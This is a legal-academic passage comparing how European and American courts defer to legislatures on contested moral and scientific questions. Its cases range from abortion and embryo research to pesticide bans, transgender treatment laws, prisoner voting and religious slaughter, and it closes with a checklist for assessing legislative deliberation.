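Three years before *Parrillo*, Italy had lost *Costa and Pavan v Italy* (2012) because of an inconsistency in the same law. The applicants were a couple who both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis and already had a child with the disease. They wanted to have IVF and test the embryos, so that doctors would implant only those without the disease. Italian law forbade this test but allowed the woman to abort a foetus that tested positive for the disease. The Court found unanimously that this violated Article 8. It noted that only two of the 32 other states it had examined, Austria and Switzerland, banned the embryo test.

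Courts can use this kind of argument without taking a view on moral status. Italy could not justify its ban on embryo testing by the value of the embryo while offering the same couple an abortion at a later stage of development. The argument is less useful against a state that is consistently strict, since a law that banned both the testing and the abortion would have been much harsher but coherent.

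In *Parrillo* the Court limited the argument from inconsistency to inconsistencies that directly affect the person complaining. The two contradictory rules in *Costa and Pavan* applied to the same couple, whereas Ms Parrillo was not seeking an abortion or using imported stem cells. This is a good answer on abortion, where the mother's interests explain why the law protects the foetus less, but a weaker one on imported cells, because their use casts doubt on how seriously Italy took the aim for which it restricted Ms Parrillo's choice.

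The third woman in *A, B and C* also won because of a defect in how the law worked. Irish law already entitled her to an abortion if her life was at risk, but gave her no procedure for establishing that it was. A doctor who judged the risk wrongly could go to prison. The Court allowed Ireland a broad margin in choosing the grounds for abortion, but held that once it had chosen them, the legal framework for applying them had to be coherent and take account of the interests involved. The ruling in her favour was unanimous (UK Human Rights Blog, *Ireland must make access to abortion easier in life threatening situations*, 2010).

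Strasbourg decided the recent Polish cases on Article 8's requirement that any interference with private life be "in accordance with the law". A state must meet this requirement before it can rely on its margin. In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that abortion on the ground of foetal abnormality was unconstitutional. In *M.L. v Poland* (2023), a woman whose foetus had Down's syndrome had arranged an abortion at a Warsaw hospital. The hospital cancelled it when the ruling took effect, and she went to the Netherlands instead. Strasbourg found a violation by five votes to two, because the bench that made the ruling included irregularly appointed judges.

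*A.R. v Poland*, decided in November 2025, concerned the three months between the ruling's announcement and its official publication, when it took effect. During that time the applicant learned that her foetus had a genetic condition, and she had to decide what to do without knowing how long abortion would remain lawful. She too went to the Netherlands, and the Court again found a violation of Article 8. Neither judgment decided how much protection a foetus may have. If the Polish parliament validly enacted the same restriction, the Court would have to decide whether its reasoning in *A, B and C* still holds.

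### Does the Court use consensus consistently?

De Londras and Dzehtsiarou, in *A, B & C v Ireland, Decision of 17 December 2010* (2013), summarise the academic criticisms of European consensus. Some scholars think that the Court identifies it without enough rigour. Others object that it makes the meaning of the Convention depend on what states happen to do. The five Grand Chamber judgments give some support to the complaint about rigour:

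| Case | What the Court compared | What it found | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vo* | When life begins | No consensus | Left to states |
| *Evans* | When consent to the use of embryos becomes final | No consensus | Wide |
| *A, B and C* | Grounds for lawful abortion | Consensus on broader access | Still broad |
| *S.H.* | Donated sperm and eggs in IVF | Clear trend towards allowing them | Still wide |
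| *Parrillo* | Research on human embryos | No consensus | Wide |

In these cases, disagreement among states favoured the state before the Court, and a consensus against that state did not defeat it. Whether the Court found a consensus also depended on which question it compared states on. In *A, B and C* it found a consensus on abortion but discounted it because of the states' older disagreement about when life begins.

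Whether most states in *Parrillo* allowed research on embryos depends on how one treats states without a rule. Of the 40 other states the Court examined, 17 allowed it, three restricted it about as tightly as Italy, four banned research on embryonic stem cells and 16 did not regulate the matter. The 17 are a minority of all 40 states but a clear majority of the 24 with a rule. Sajó noted that few states were restrictive but declined to argue the point. The Court could reasonably reply that a state without a rule has not agreed to anything, and that practice in those states varied.

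The best defence of the Court is that agreement among states should affect its decisions differently from disagreement. An international court has little common ground on which to impose one answer when states disagree. Agreement gives it some, but a count of national laws cannot prove that the Convention requires what most of them provide. If it could, Irish voters would have been bound by choices made in other countries' parliaments. Letsas's objection to letting a majority decide what a right protects also applies to a majority of states.

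This defence justifies treating consensus as evidence, but it does not fully justify *A, B and C*. The dissenters pointed out that the Court usually treats a consensus as decisively narrowing the margin. If the Court departs from that practice, it should explain why the evidence is weak in that case. It did so in *S.H.*, where it said that the trend was recent and unsettled, but in *A, B and C* it relied on a doubtful inference from the question of the foetus's status to the question of how to balance its interests against the woman's.

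### Is the moral margin mostly for reproduction?

A second objection is that the Court respects a nation's moral views mainly when they restrict reproduction, so women bear much of the burden. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), it held that Northern Ireland could not criminalise sex between consenting men, because the law interfered with a most intimate part of private life. The Court reached this decision even though it accepted that many people there sincerely opposed reform. Pregnancy is at least as intimate, but in *A, B and C* the moral views of the majority prevailed.

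The objection is too broad a description of the case law. The Court also deferred on obscenity in *Handyside* and on assisted dying in *Karsai*. In 2024 it upheld Belgian bans on slaughter without stunning, accepting that public morals can include animal welfare. On abortion, however, the Court allowed profound moral views to outweigh a consensus it had expressly recognised, and the dissenters knew of no earlier example.

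The Court's best reply is that *Dudgeon* and *A, B and C* involved different kinds of moral disagreement. The men in *Dudgeon* affected nobody but themselves, so the law enforced a view about how they should live. People who oppose abortion believe that it kills someone with a claim to protection, and a state cannot decide whether they are right by leaving each woman to choose. This is a good reason to give the state more room on abortion than on consensual sex, but it does not show that the state should be allowed to forbid abortions needed for a woman's health.

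The reply is weaker for *Parrillo* if Sajó was right that the embryos had no prospect of implantation. It also barely applies to *S.H.*, where the ban did not protect an existing embryo or foetus. Austria argued that egg donation could leave a child with two biological mothers and lead to the exploitation of poor women as donors. Those are legitimate concerns about other people, but they are partly predictions, which could be checked against evidence from countries that already allowed egg donation.

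## Testing a legislature's claim that the science is uncertain

The Belgian legislatures that banned slaughter without stunning could cite a scientific consensus, but legislatures rarely can. For years, the European Court of Human Rights accepted doubt among doctors as a reason to leave the legal recognition of transgender people to states. Doubt is easy to claim, and it can support opposite laws. A legislature that doesn't know whether a drug is dangerous may ban it to be safe, or allow it until somebody proves harm. A court that defers whenever the science is uncertain will uphold either law, so courts need a way to check that the doubt is genuine and that the law is a sensible response to it.

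European Union courts apply manifest-error review to complex technical decisions, which means they look for a clear mistake rather than the best answer. They still expect the institution to have done scientific work before deciding. American courts, by contrast, apply rational-basis review to most laws and uphold a law if they can conceive of any facts that would rationally link it to a legitimate aim.

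### An antibiotic in animal feed

Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which doctors needed closely related drugs to treat. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

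In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer argued that the EU institutions had carried out the risk assessment badly and misapplied the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before the science is settled. The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP's summary of the case. Its judgment also set out what an institution must have before it can act on an uncertain risk.

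A legislature that claims the science is uncertain must have a risk assessment. *Precautionary Principle*, a case note on the judgment, quotes the Court's explanation that the assessment is meant to estimate how probable a harmful effect is and how serious it would be. The assessment need not provide conclusive evidence that the risk is real, but it must rest on more than "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", and experts must base it on the best data available at the time. The institutions then decide how much risk is acceptable, although they may not insist on zero risk. After Rudner's argument about inductive risk, courts can still use roughly the Court's division, in which scientists estimate the probability and politicians set the threshold.

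The Council did not have to follow its committee. The Court observed that experts have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. An institution that departs from their opinion must still give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Court did not decide which scientists were right, but found that the Council met this requirement because it had accepted parts of the committee's analysis and relied on reports by the World Health Organization and several national bodies.

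The same judges of the Court of First Instance ruled that day on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). The institutions had acted without an opinion from the committee on that substance. The Court held that they could do so only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity, but found that they had enough such guarantees.

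One worry about *Pfizer* is that a determined institution can nearly always find a respectable report that supports it. The duty to give scientific reasons won't prevent that, but it does require the institution to put its case in writing, where a company's scientists can attack it and a court can check whether it answers the committee's points.

### Two pesticide rulings on one day

On 17 May 2018, the General Court decided two challenges to limits the European Commission had imposed on pesticides in 2013 to protect bees. *Bayer CropScience v Commission* concerned three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a treated plant into its pollen and nectar. *BASF Agro v Commission* concerned another insecticide, fipronil.

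The EU had already approved all these substances, so the Commission had to show that they no longer met the conditions for approval. The Court held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubt about their safety was enough, even if it left the scientific question open. The Commission did not have to prove that the substances were killing bees. The European Food Safety Authority had found several risks to honeybees and many gaps in the data. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, lost their entire case, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

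The Commission's own guidelines on the precautionary principle require it to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. In the neonicotinoid case, the file showed that the Commission had considered the likely effects on farming and the environment. In BASF's challenge to the fipronil restrictions, the Commission conceded that it had made no such assessment, and the Court annulled most of the restrictions. The Court described the duty as a specific expression of proportionality, since an institution cannot know that a measure is proportionate without comparing its advantages and disadvantages.

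The Court decided the fipronil case on the Commission's failure to compare the alternatives, not on the strength of the evidence about bees. A regulator can be right about a risk and still choose a bad remedy, for instance if farmers would replace the banned pesticide with one that is worse for bees. Only a comparison of the alternatives would reveal this, and the Court did not demand a long one. The requirement therefore has a purpose, even though a critic could call the ruling formalistic because the Commission might have kept its restrictions by writing a few pages first.

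All these rulings reviewed measures that the Council or Commission took under powers granted by earlier legislation. The EU courts review laws that the European Parliament and Council make together less strictly. In 2019 the Court of Justice rejected a Czech challenge to stricter firearms rules. No full impact assessment supported the rules, but the Court found that the legislature had enough other information.

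### An error about the density of a powder

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powder forms of it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The Commission followed the opinion of the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, so *Pfizer*'s rule about departing from expert advice did not apply. Manufacturers and suppliers claimed that the committee had made a mistake.

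The committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing in large amounts of the powder. Overloading rats' lungs with almost any dust can cause tumours, so researchers can learn little about the substance itself from tumours that arise this way. The committee therefore had to estimate how full the lungs had been. It used the density of single particles, but the particles tend to form clumps, which are less dense and take up more room. The General Court held in 2022 that the committee had therefore underestimated the overload. It found a manifest error and annulled the classification.

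France and the Commission appealed. An adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Ćapeta, thought the General Court had overstepped its role by replacing the experts' scientific judgment with its own. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It agreed that the General Court had gone too far in part of its reasoning, but upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered everything relevant to the study.

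The distinction is fine, but a court can apply it. Judges are badly placed to choose the correct density for clumps of pigment in a rat's lung, but they can tell whether the experts considered the clumping, just as they can tell whether a report mentions a study that contradicts it. Courts applying manifest-error review therefore allow latitude in the conclusions but check fairly strictly what went into them. The EU courts had already said in a 2005 merger case that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes all the relevant data.

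### How American courts came to defer to uncertainty

The American rule goes back to *Jacobson v Massachusetts* (1905), which arose from a smallpox outbreak. Henning Jacobson refused the vaccination his city required, and a court fined him five dollars. He wanted to present evidence from doctors who thought vaccination useless or dangerous. The Supreme Court held that the legislature had known of both views and was entitled to choose between them, but it kept the power to strike down a health law with no real or substantial relation to public health. Most of the medical profession disagreed with Jacobson, so the legislature had sided with the stronger evidence.

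*Marshall v United States* (1974) concerned an Act of Congress that offered some convicted drug addicts treatment instead of prison, but excluded those with two or more earlier felony convictions. Doctors couldn't reliably say which addicts would benefit from treatment. The Court upheld the exclusion and said that legislators need especially broad options in areas full of medical and scientific uncertainty.

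Michael Jones, the defendant in *Jones v United States* (1983), had tried to steal a jacket, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a hospital, which could keep him until he regained his sanity or was no longer dangerous. He argued that psychiatric research did not support the assumption that people like him remained dangerous. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress's power to legislate did not depend on the research, and that courts should give particular deference to reasonable legislative judgments when the science is uncertain.

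Courts now quote *Gonzales v Carhart* (2007) for its statement that legislatures have "wide discretion to pass legislation in areas where there is medical and scientific uncertainty". Congress had banned a method of late abortion without an exception for cases where it would be safer for the woman. Many obstetricians believed that it sometimes was safer, and others disagreed. The US Supreme Court said that it owed Congress no uncritical deference on facts where constitutional rights were at stake. It found that Congress was wrong to say that no medical schools taught the procedure and that doctors had reached a consensus that it was never necessary. The Court still deferred to Congress and upheld the ban by five votes to four, because the disagreement among doctors was real.

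Seven years earlier, in *Stenberg v Carhart*, the Court had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same medical disagreement. It reasoned that if a substantial body of doctors thinks a procedure safer for some women, banning it may endanger them, so the law needs an exception. By 2007 the Court had changed its view of who should bear the risk while doctors disagreed. Rudner's argument suggests that no amount of medical evidence could have settled that question.

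The Supreme Court was stricter still in *Whole Woman's Health v Hellerstedt* (2016). Texas required abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital and required clinics to meet the standards of surgical centres. The lower court had thought that legislatures, not judges, must resolve medical uncertainty. The Supreme Court called that inconsistent with its case law and weighed the rules' benefits against their burdens. Texas admitted that it knew of no woman who would have received better treatment because of the admitting-privileges rule. Together, the two rules would have closed most of the state's clinics. The Court struck both down by five votes to three.

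This stricter approach depended on a constitutional right to abortion, which the Court abolished in *Dobbs v Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Courts now apply rational-basis review to abortion laws. The clinic challenging Mississippi's ban had relied on a medical consensus to dispute the state's interest in sparing the foetus pain, but the Court still counted reducing foetal pain among the state's legitimate interests. So at least under rational-basis review, a legislature can protect a being against pain even when experts agree that it does not feel pain at that stage.

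### Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones

In 2023 Tennessee passed a law, SB1, that barred doctors from giving puberty blockers or hormones to minors to help them live as the other sex, or to treat distress about their sex. The law allowed the same drugs for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty. Three transgender teenagers, their parents and a doctor challenged it under the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025).

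The choice of test mattered most. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that classify by sex, which requires the state to show that its law is substantially related to an important objective. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that SB1 classified patients only by age and by the medical use of the drug. The law barred both boys and girls from receiving hormones for gender dysphoria, which is distress caused by a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. He reasoned that the law did not classify by transgender status either, because the patients who could still receive the drugs for other conditions included both transgender minors and other minors. Since he found no classification by sex or transgender status, the Court applied rational-basis review.

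Tennessee had found that the treatments could cause sterility and other harm, that the long-term evidence was poor, that minors were too immature to understand the consequences and that some patients later regretted the treatment. Roberts held that the ban "responds directly to that uncertainty". The challengers objected that the drugs were no safer when doctors prescribed them for other purposes. Roberts replied that this might be true, but that the drugs might also carry greater risks when used for gender dysphoria, as Tennessee had determined. Under rational-basis review, that possibility was enough without proof that it was correct.

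The majority also cited the Cass Review, commissioned by England's National Health Service, which called the evidence for these treatments "remarkably weak". The review came out in April 2024, a year after Tennessee enacted its ban, so it could not have justified the ban under *Pfizer*, under which a court considers the data available when the institution decided. Tennessee's legislators had, however, cited the doubts of health authorities in Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom. Justice Sotomayor noted in dissent that Norway, Sweden and England had restricted the treatments without banning them all. Evidence that justifies caution does not necessarily justify a complete ban, but rational-basis review doesn't require the state to explain why it chose one.

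### Thomas on experts

The challengers said that every major American medical association supported access to the treatments. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority and wrote separately to explain why the associations' support should not matter. He argued that experts had no authority to overrule a legislature's choices, and that they did not agree, given the doubts abroad. He considered whether a child can consent to treatment that may leave her infertile to be an ethical question for the states. He also said that the experts in this field had damaged their credibility, and pointed to the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, whose guidelines many American doctors follow. The association had removed age limits for surgery from its 2022 guidelines after pressure from a senior official in the Biden administration, who feared that listing ages would lead to hostile legislation.

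Thomas's last point is the strongest. A court that gives weight to a professional body because of its expertise should give it less if the body changed its advice for political reasons. But that supports examining the experts' evidence rather than ignoring it, and Thomas himself relied on the Cass Review and several medical papers, as Sotomayor observed. His first point, that unelected scientists don't make the law, is also accepted in *Pfizer*, but under that judgment an institution that rejects their advice must still answer it.

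Thomas also warned that deference to expertise had helped make eugenics respectable, and cited *Buck v Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed Virginia to sterilise people against their will. The example doesn't clearly support his argument, because the Court in *Buck* upheld an elected legislature's statute and barely examined the science. Closer review of the legislature's factual claims would have protected Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilised.

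### The dissents and "double deference"

Sotomayor thought that SB1 plainly classified by sex, because a doctor could prescribe testosterone to help a boy, but not a girl, look more like a boy. She compared Tennessee's argument with Virginia's in *Loving v Virginia* (1967), the case that ended bans on interracial marriage. Virginia had warned the Court against entering a "bog of conflicting scientific opinion" about the effects of such marriages and had said that only the legislature could resolve the question, but the Court did not defer.

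The majority's position implies that *Loving* was different because it involved an open racial classification and SB1 contained no comparable one. That may distinguish the cases in law, but *Loving* still shows that a legislature can use scientific doubt to defend prejudice. Intermediate scrutiny would have required courts to check for this. Sotomayor thought the existing record gave reason to question the ban, because Tennessee had offered little evidence that puberty blockers were more dangerous for transgender patients than for others. She would have sent the case back so that the state could "show its work". Justice Kagan agreed about the test but took no view on whether Tennessee would pass it, calling the evidence "extensive, complex, and disputed", so the challengers could still have lost under closer review.

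*Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, accuses the Court of "double deference" for first accepting Tennessee's claim that its categories were medical and had nothing to do with sex, and then applying its most lenient test, rational-basis review. The majority would say that the first step was its own reading of the statute. If that reading is right, rational-basis review follows from older cases, and the Court deferred only once. But the comment is right that a state that can describe a distinction as medical avoids the only stage at which a court would examine its medical evidence.

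Before the ruling, Joanna Wuest made a related criticism in *Evidence and Expertise in Trans Health Law*, drawing on work by Aziza Ahmed and Mary Ziegler, who describe a "jurisprudence of uncertainty" in abortion cases. In their account, advocacy groups and small medical associations exaggerated the risks of routine procedures so that legislatures could claim the science was unsettled. In *Carhart*, for example, the Court accepted that some women come to regret abortions while admitting that it had found "no reliable data" on how many. Wuest thinks the same has happened with treatment for transgender minors, but concedes that many of the claims draw on real conflicts among clinicians. Rational-basis review does not require courts to examine the evidence, which they would have to do to tell real doubt from exaggerated doubt.

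The reach of *Skrmetti* is still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) notes that the Court did not decide whether laws that do classify by transgender status deserve closer review. The Court also told lower courts to reconsider several rulings in favour of transgender adults, including two on health insurance.

### Two decisions of 2026

In *Chiles v Salazar* (31 March 2026), the Court limited the rule. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from giving minors conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), the Court held by eight votes to one that a counsellor who only talks to her clients is engaged in speech, so the ban had to pass strict scrutiny. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing,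 according to SCOTUSblog, that Colorado and 25 other states had acted on a broad professional consensus that the therapy does not work.

Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that a state may reject a medical consensus, as Tennessee did, but may not act on one, as Colorado did. It concludes that the Court's preferred outcome explains the difference. The votes don't fit that explanation very well, since Kagan and Sotomayor dissented in *Skrmetti* but voted against Colorado. There is also an ordinary legal explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* notes that Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority in *Chiles*, distinguished talk from prescribing medication. Still, the two rulings show that the state of the evidence has little effect on the level of review, since in each case the Court chose the test based on the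 kind of law at issue before it considered what doctors knew.

*West Virginia v B.P.J.*, decided on 30 June 2026, extended the rule. West Virginia and Idaho restrict girls' and women's school teams to biological females. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes* (2026) explains that this time the Court required the laws to be substantially related to important interests, which it identified as safety and fair competition. The laws met this stricter test, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides West Virginia v. B.P.J., ex rel. Jackson* (2026) reports that the Court still left the continuing medical and scientific debate to legislatures. All nine justices agreed that the bans did not breach the federal statute against sex discrimination in education, but only six found them constitutional (AP, *Supreme Court upholds state laws banning transgender girls and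 women*).

Sotomayor wanted a lower court to determine whether transgender girls who have never gone through male puberty, such as the West Virginian plaintiff Becky Pepper-Jackson, have any physical advantage in sport. Without that inquiry, she wrote, a state could exclude such girls because it thinks they have an advantage, "even if the facts show that they do not" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If she is right, the dissenters in *Skrmetti* expected too much of intermediate scrutiny, because a state might satisfy it by showing that experts disagree. It is too early to be sure, because a later court could confine *B.P.J.* to sport, where average physical differences between the sexes matter in a way they may not elsewhere.

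### Boiling lobsters under both tests

Suppose that a legislature's scientific advisers report that lobsters probably feel pain when cooks boil them alive. They rely on several experiments, although other zoologists interpret the results differently. Stunning the lobsters first would cost each restaurant a modest sum. The legislature may ban live boiling, which would be a protective law, or leave lobsters out of its animal welfare statute, which would be an exclusionary one. If courts applied the *Pfizer* and *BASF* rules to the legislature as strictly as they apply them to the Commission, the results would be roughly as follows:

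| What the legislature did | Manifest-error review | Rational-basis review |
|---|---|---|
| Banned live boiling after considering the report and the cost | Upheld | Upheld |
| Banned it without considering the cost | Annulled | Upheld |
| Banned it on a hunch, before any scientific assessment | Annulled | Upheld |
| Left lobsters out, saying only that the evidence was "insufficient" | Open to challenge | Upheld |
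| Left lobsters out, accepting that they may suffer but judging the burden on restaurants too great | Probably upheld | Upheld |

Under rational-basis review, a court will uphold a law based on either the view that lobsters suffer or the view that they don't, because a judge can conceive of facts that support each one. It makes no difference whether any legislator read the report.

Lobsters go unprotected in both the fourth and fifth rows, but a court applying manifest-error review would treat the two cases differently. A legislature that calls the evidence "insufficient" has rejected its advisers' conclusion, so it must answer them with science of comparable quality. If it accepts the conclusion but decides that restaurants matter more, the democratic ground for deference applies. The review doesn't force the legislature to protect lobsters, but it does prevent it from presenting a decision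 about how much they matter as a finding about what they feel.

That advantage is partly theoretical. The EU courts developed these rules in response to claims by companies that had lost money, and a restaurant could use them against a ban. Even if a court let someone sue on the lobsters' behalf, that person would still have to show that the legislature had a legal duty to act on an uncertain risk. An American challenger would face the further difficulty that no court treats classification by species as suspect. The transgender teenagers in *Skrmetti* could at least argue for a stricter test, because the Constitution guarantees equal protection to every person and the Court already treats classification by sex as suspect.

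## Judging the quality of the legislature's deliberation

The Strasbourg Court, unlike an American court applying rational-basis review, often asks what legislators considered before they passed a law. Under this procedural review, deference depends on how carefully the legislature and the national courts considered the rights at stake. Judges therefore read the legislative record, meaning the drafts, committee reports, expert evidence, debates and votes that preceded the law.

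The two grounds for deferring assume that the legislature looked into the facts and decided the disputed question, and the record shows whether it did. *Animal Welfare v Religious Freedom* (Ní Chinnéide and Van de Graaf, 2024) reports that scholars have noticed a "procedural turn" towards reviewing the legislature's deliberation, especially since the Brighton Declaration of 2012.

### A voting ban without a debate

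John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter when he challenged the British law that barred convicted prisoners from voting. The ban covered about 48,000 people, whether their sentence was one day or life. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2)* (2005), the Grand Chamber accepted that states have a wide margin in organising elections, but found a violation by twelve votes to five.

The government argued that Parliament had approved the ban many times. A cross-party conference had unanimously recommended it in 1968, and in 2000 Parliament had given the vote to prisoners awaiting trial but not to convicted ones. The Court conceded that Parliament might have affirmed the ban by implication, but it found no substantive debate on whether a general ban was still justified in light of modern penal policy and human rights standards. The English judges had not assessed the ban's proportionality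 either, because they thought the matter was for Parliament, so neither Parliament nor the courts had made the judgment that the government was asking Strasbourg to respect.

The Court's second reason was that the ban applied automatically, whatever the offence or the prisoner's circumstances. It held that this fell outside "any acceptable margin of appreciation, however wide that margin might be". The *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Wildhaber, Costa, Lorenzen, Kovler and Jebens* (2005) stressed that the Convention's article on elections, as originally interpreted, set no conditions about who may vote and required only that the people could freely express their opinion.

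### An advertising ban after years of scrutiny

In 2005 the campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to broadcast a 20-second television advertisement showing a girl chained in an animal's cage and then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that checked advertisements refused to clear it because the Communications Act 2003 banned paid political advertising on television and radio by campaign groups as well as parties. The group relied on *VgT v Switzerland* (2001), in which the Strasbourg Court had ruled for another animal-protection group whose advertisement Swiss television had refused.

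In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights describes how Parliament came to keep the ban on political advertising on television and radio. In 1998 a committee on party funding, which had visited five countries, recommended keeping it. After the Court's ruling in *VgT*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Eric Barendt, a professor of media law, who thought it "monstrous" to keep a charity such as Amnesty off the air and proposed spending limits instead. The Joint Committee warned that a court would probably find a total ban incompatible with the Convention, and asked ministers to look for a narrower one.

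Ministers considered a narrower ban that would cover party advertisements at all times and other political advertisements only around elections, with limits on airtime for the rest and on broadcasters' revenue from them. They concluded that this would be very hard to run and would still let much political advertising through. The television regulator had also warned that parties could easily set up front organisations. The minister then told Parliament that she could not state that the bill was compatible with the Convention and explained why, and no member opposed the ban.

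The British courts upheld the ban on political advertising, as did the Grand Chamber, by nine votes to eight. *ECtHR Dismisses Animal Defenders “Political Advertising” Art.10 application* (2013) reports that the majority gave considerable weight to the ban's approval by Parliament and the national courts. Voorhoof (2013), in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, calls the judgment controversial and contrasts it with the Court's earlier approach in *VgT*. One dissenting opinion, which Lexploria reproduces, accepted that it may be useful to assess the choices behind a general rule, so not all eight dissenters thought the record irrelevant.

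The two British cases differ in the alternatives each ban left open, as well as in their parliamentary records. Animal Defenders could still show its film on the internet, while prisoners had no substitute for voting. Parliament's long scrutiny helped save the advertising ban, but similar scrutiny might therefore not have saved the voting ban. The House of Commons debated prisoner voting in February 2011 and backed the ban by 234 votes to 22, but the European Court of Human Rights kept finding violations because the law had not changed.

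### Slaughter without stunning in Belgium

Belgian law requires slaughterhouses to stun vertebrates before killing them, but it used to exempt religious slaughter. Flanders removed the exemption in 2017 and Wallonia in 2018. Both regions still allow religious slaughter if the stunning is reversible, meaning that the animal would wake up if its throat were not cut. Reversible stunning was not ready for cattle, so for now Flanders lets slaughterers stun them immediately after the cut. Muslim organisations and Muslim and Jewish individuals challenged the decrees. The Jewish applicants said that any stunning makes the meat non-kosher.

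The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the Flemish decree. An EU regulation exempts religious slaughter from its stunning requirement but lets member states protect animals more strictly. In *Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België* (2020), the Court of Justice held, against the advice of its Advocate General, that Flanders could require reversible stunning. It cited opinions of the European Food Safety Authority as evidence of a scientific consensus that prior stunning is the best way to reduce an animal's suffering at slaughter. It also noted that the decree affected only one aspect of the rite and followed a wide-ranging debate. The Constitutional Court then upheld both decrees.

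### Animal welfare as public morals

The Convention allows a state to restrict religious practice only for the aims listed in its Article 9, which include health, morals and the rights of others. Animal welfare is not on the list, and the applicants argued that the Convention protects only human beings. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2024) notes that the Court had never before decided whether animal welfare could fall under one of these aims. In paragraphs 93 to 102 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the judges reasoned as follows:

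1. The Convention does not protect animal welfare as such.
2. "Morals" in Article 9 cover more than human dignity in relations between people. The Court had already accepted in *Friend v United Kingdom* that a hunting ban protected morals.
3. Moral views change, and judges must read the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. This applies to the reasons for restricting rights as well as to the rights themselves.
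4. Many people in Flanders and Wallonia regard animal welfare as a moral value. The Constitutional Court had said so, and the two parliaments had passed the decrees by 88 votes to none and 66 to none, with a few abstentions. Other European states had similar laws.
5. So a state may protect animal welfare as part of public morals.

On this reasoning, a state may protect animals because people care about them. The Court stressed that it was not deciding whether the Convention requires stunning. The judgment therefore supports protective laws that legislators choose to pass, but it gives animals no claim against a legislature that does not protect them.

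The fourth step is open to Letsas's objection that a majority should not be able to restrict a right simply by showing that it holds a moral view. The applicants similarly complained that the opinions of one part of the population were overriding the religious freedom of another. The Court's best answer is its later reliance on the scientific consensus about stunning, because if the animals suffer, the decrees do more than express disapproval of how other people worship.

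### How the Court assessed the Belgian record

The Court held that the margin "cannot be a narrow one" (paragraph 107). The case concerned relations between the state and religion, and European states had no clear consensus, although they were gradually giving animals more protection. The Court then examined the quality of the parliamentary and judicial scrutiny (paragraphs 109 to 119).

Belgian legislators had proposed bills on the subject since 1995. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, said in 2006 that ending the exemption would restrict religious freedom disproportionately. In 2016 it advised the Flemish Parliament to seek a balance through dialogue with the religious communities. The Flemish minister appointed an independent intermediary, who consulted Muslim and Jewish bodies, the meat industry and an animal welfare group, and then recommended reversible stunning. The Flemish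 Parliament adopted his proposal and explained why it thought animals would still suffer serious harm under milder measures. In Wallonia the Conseil d'État objected again, and the drafters of the next text replied that their version was proportionate.

The Court was satisfied that both parliaments had weighed religious freedom expressly and at length. It also gave weight to the two earlier rounds of judicial review and said it would need strong reasons to replace a well-reasoned national judgment with its own. It unanimously found no violation, and a panel refused to refer the case to the Grand Chamber.

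The two rounds of review were less independent than they seem. EU law recognises animal welfare as an objective in its own right, which the Convention does not, and the Constitutional Court had to follow the Court of Justice on the meaning of EU law. The Strasbourg Court also relied on the legislative process three times. It treated the votes as evidence that the aim was moral, and the careful debate first as a reason for judicial restraint and then as evidence that the decrees were proportionate. A judge should be wary of this, because each use makes the next part of the test easier to pass.

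### A checklist for reading the record

These cases suggest what to look for in a legislative record, and how to recognise one that officials have assembled mainly to impress a court:

| What to check | Sign of real deliberation | Sign of staging |
|---|---|---|
| The right at stake | Legislators identified who would lose what | Only a standard sentence declares the law compatible with rights |
| Evidence | Experts reported before legislators settled the text | Officials commissioned the research after the decision |
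| People affected | They spoke while the text could still change, and the record states their objections accurately | They spoke at the end, or officials recast their objections in a weaker form |
| Adverse advice | The government published and answered it | The government left it out, or mentioned it without a reply |
| Alternatives | Legislators considered specific options and gave reasons for rejecting them | One sentence calls every alternative unworkable |
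| Similar conduct | Legislators explained why they left comparable harms alone | Nobody raised the comparison |
| Reasons | The government gives the court the same reasons it gave the legislature | New reasons appear once someone sues |

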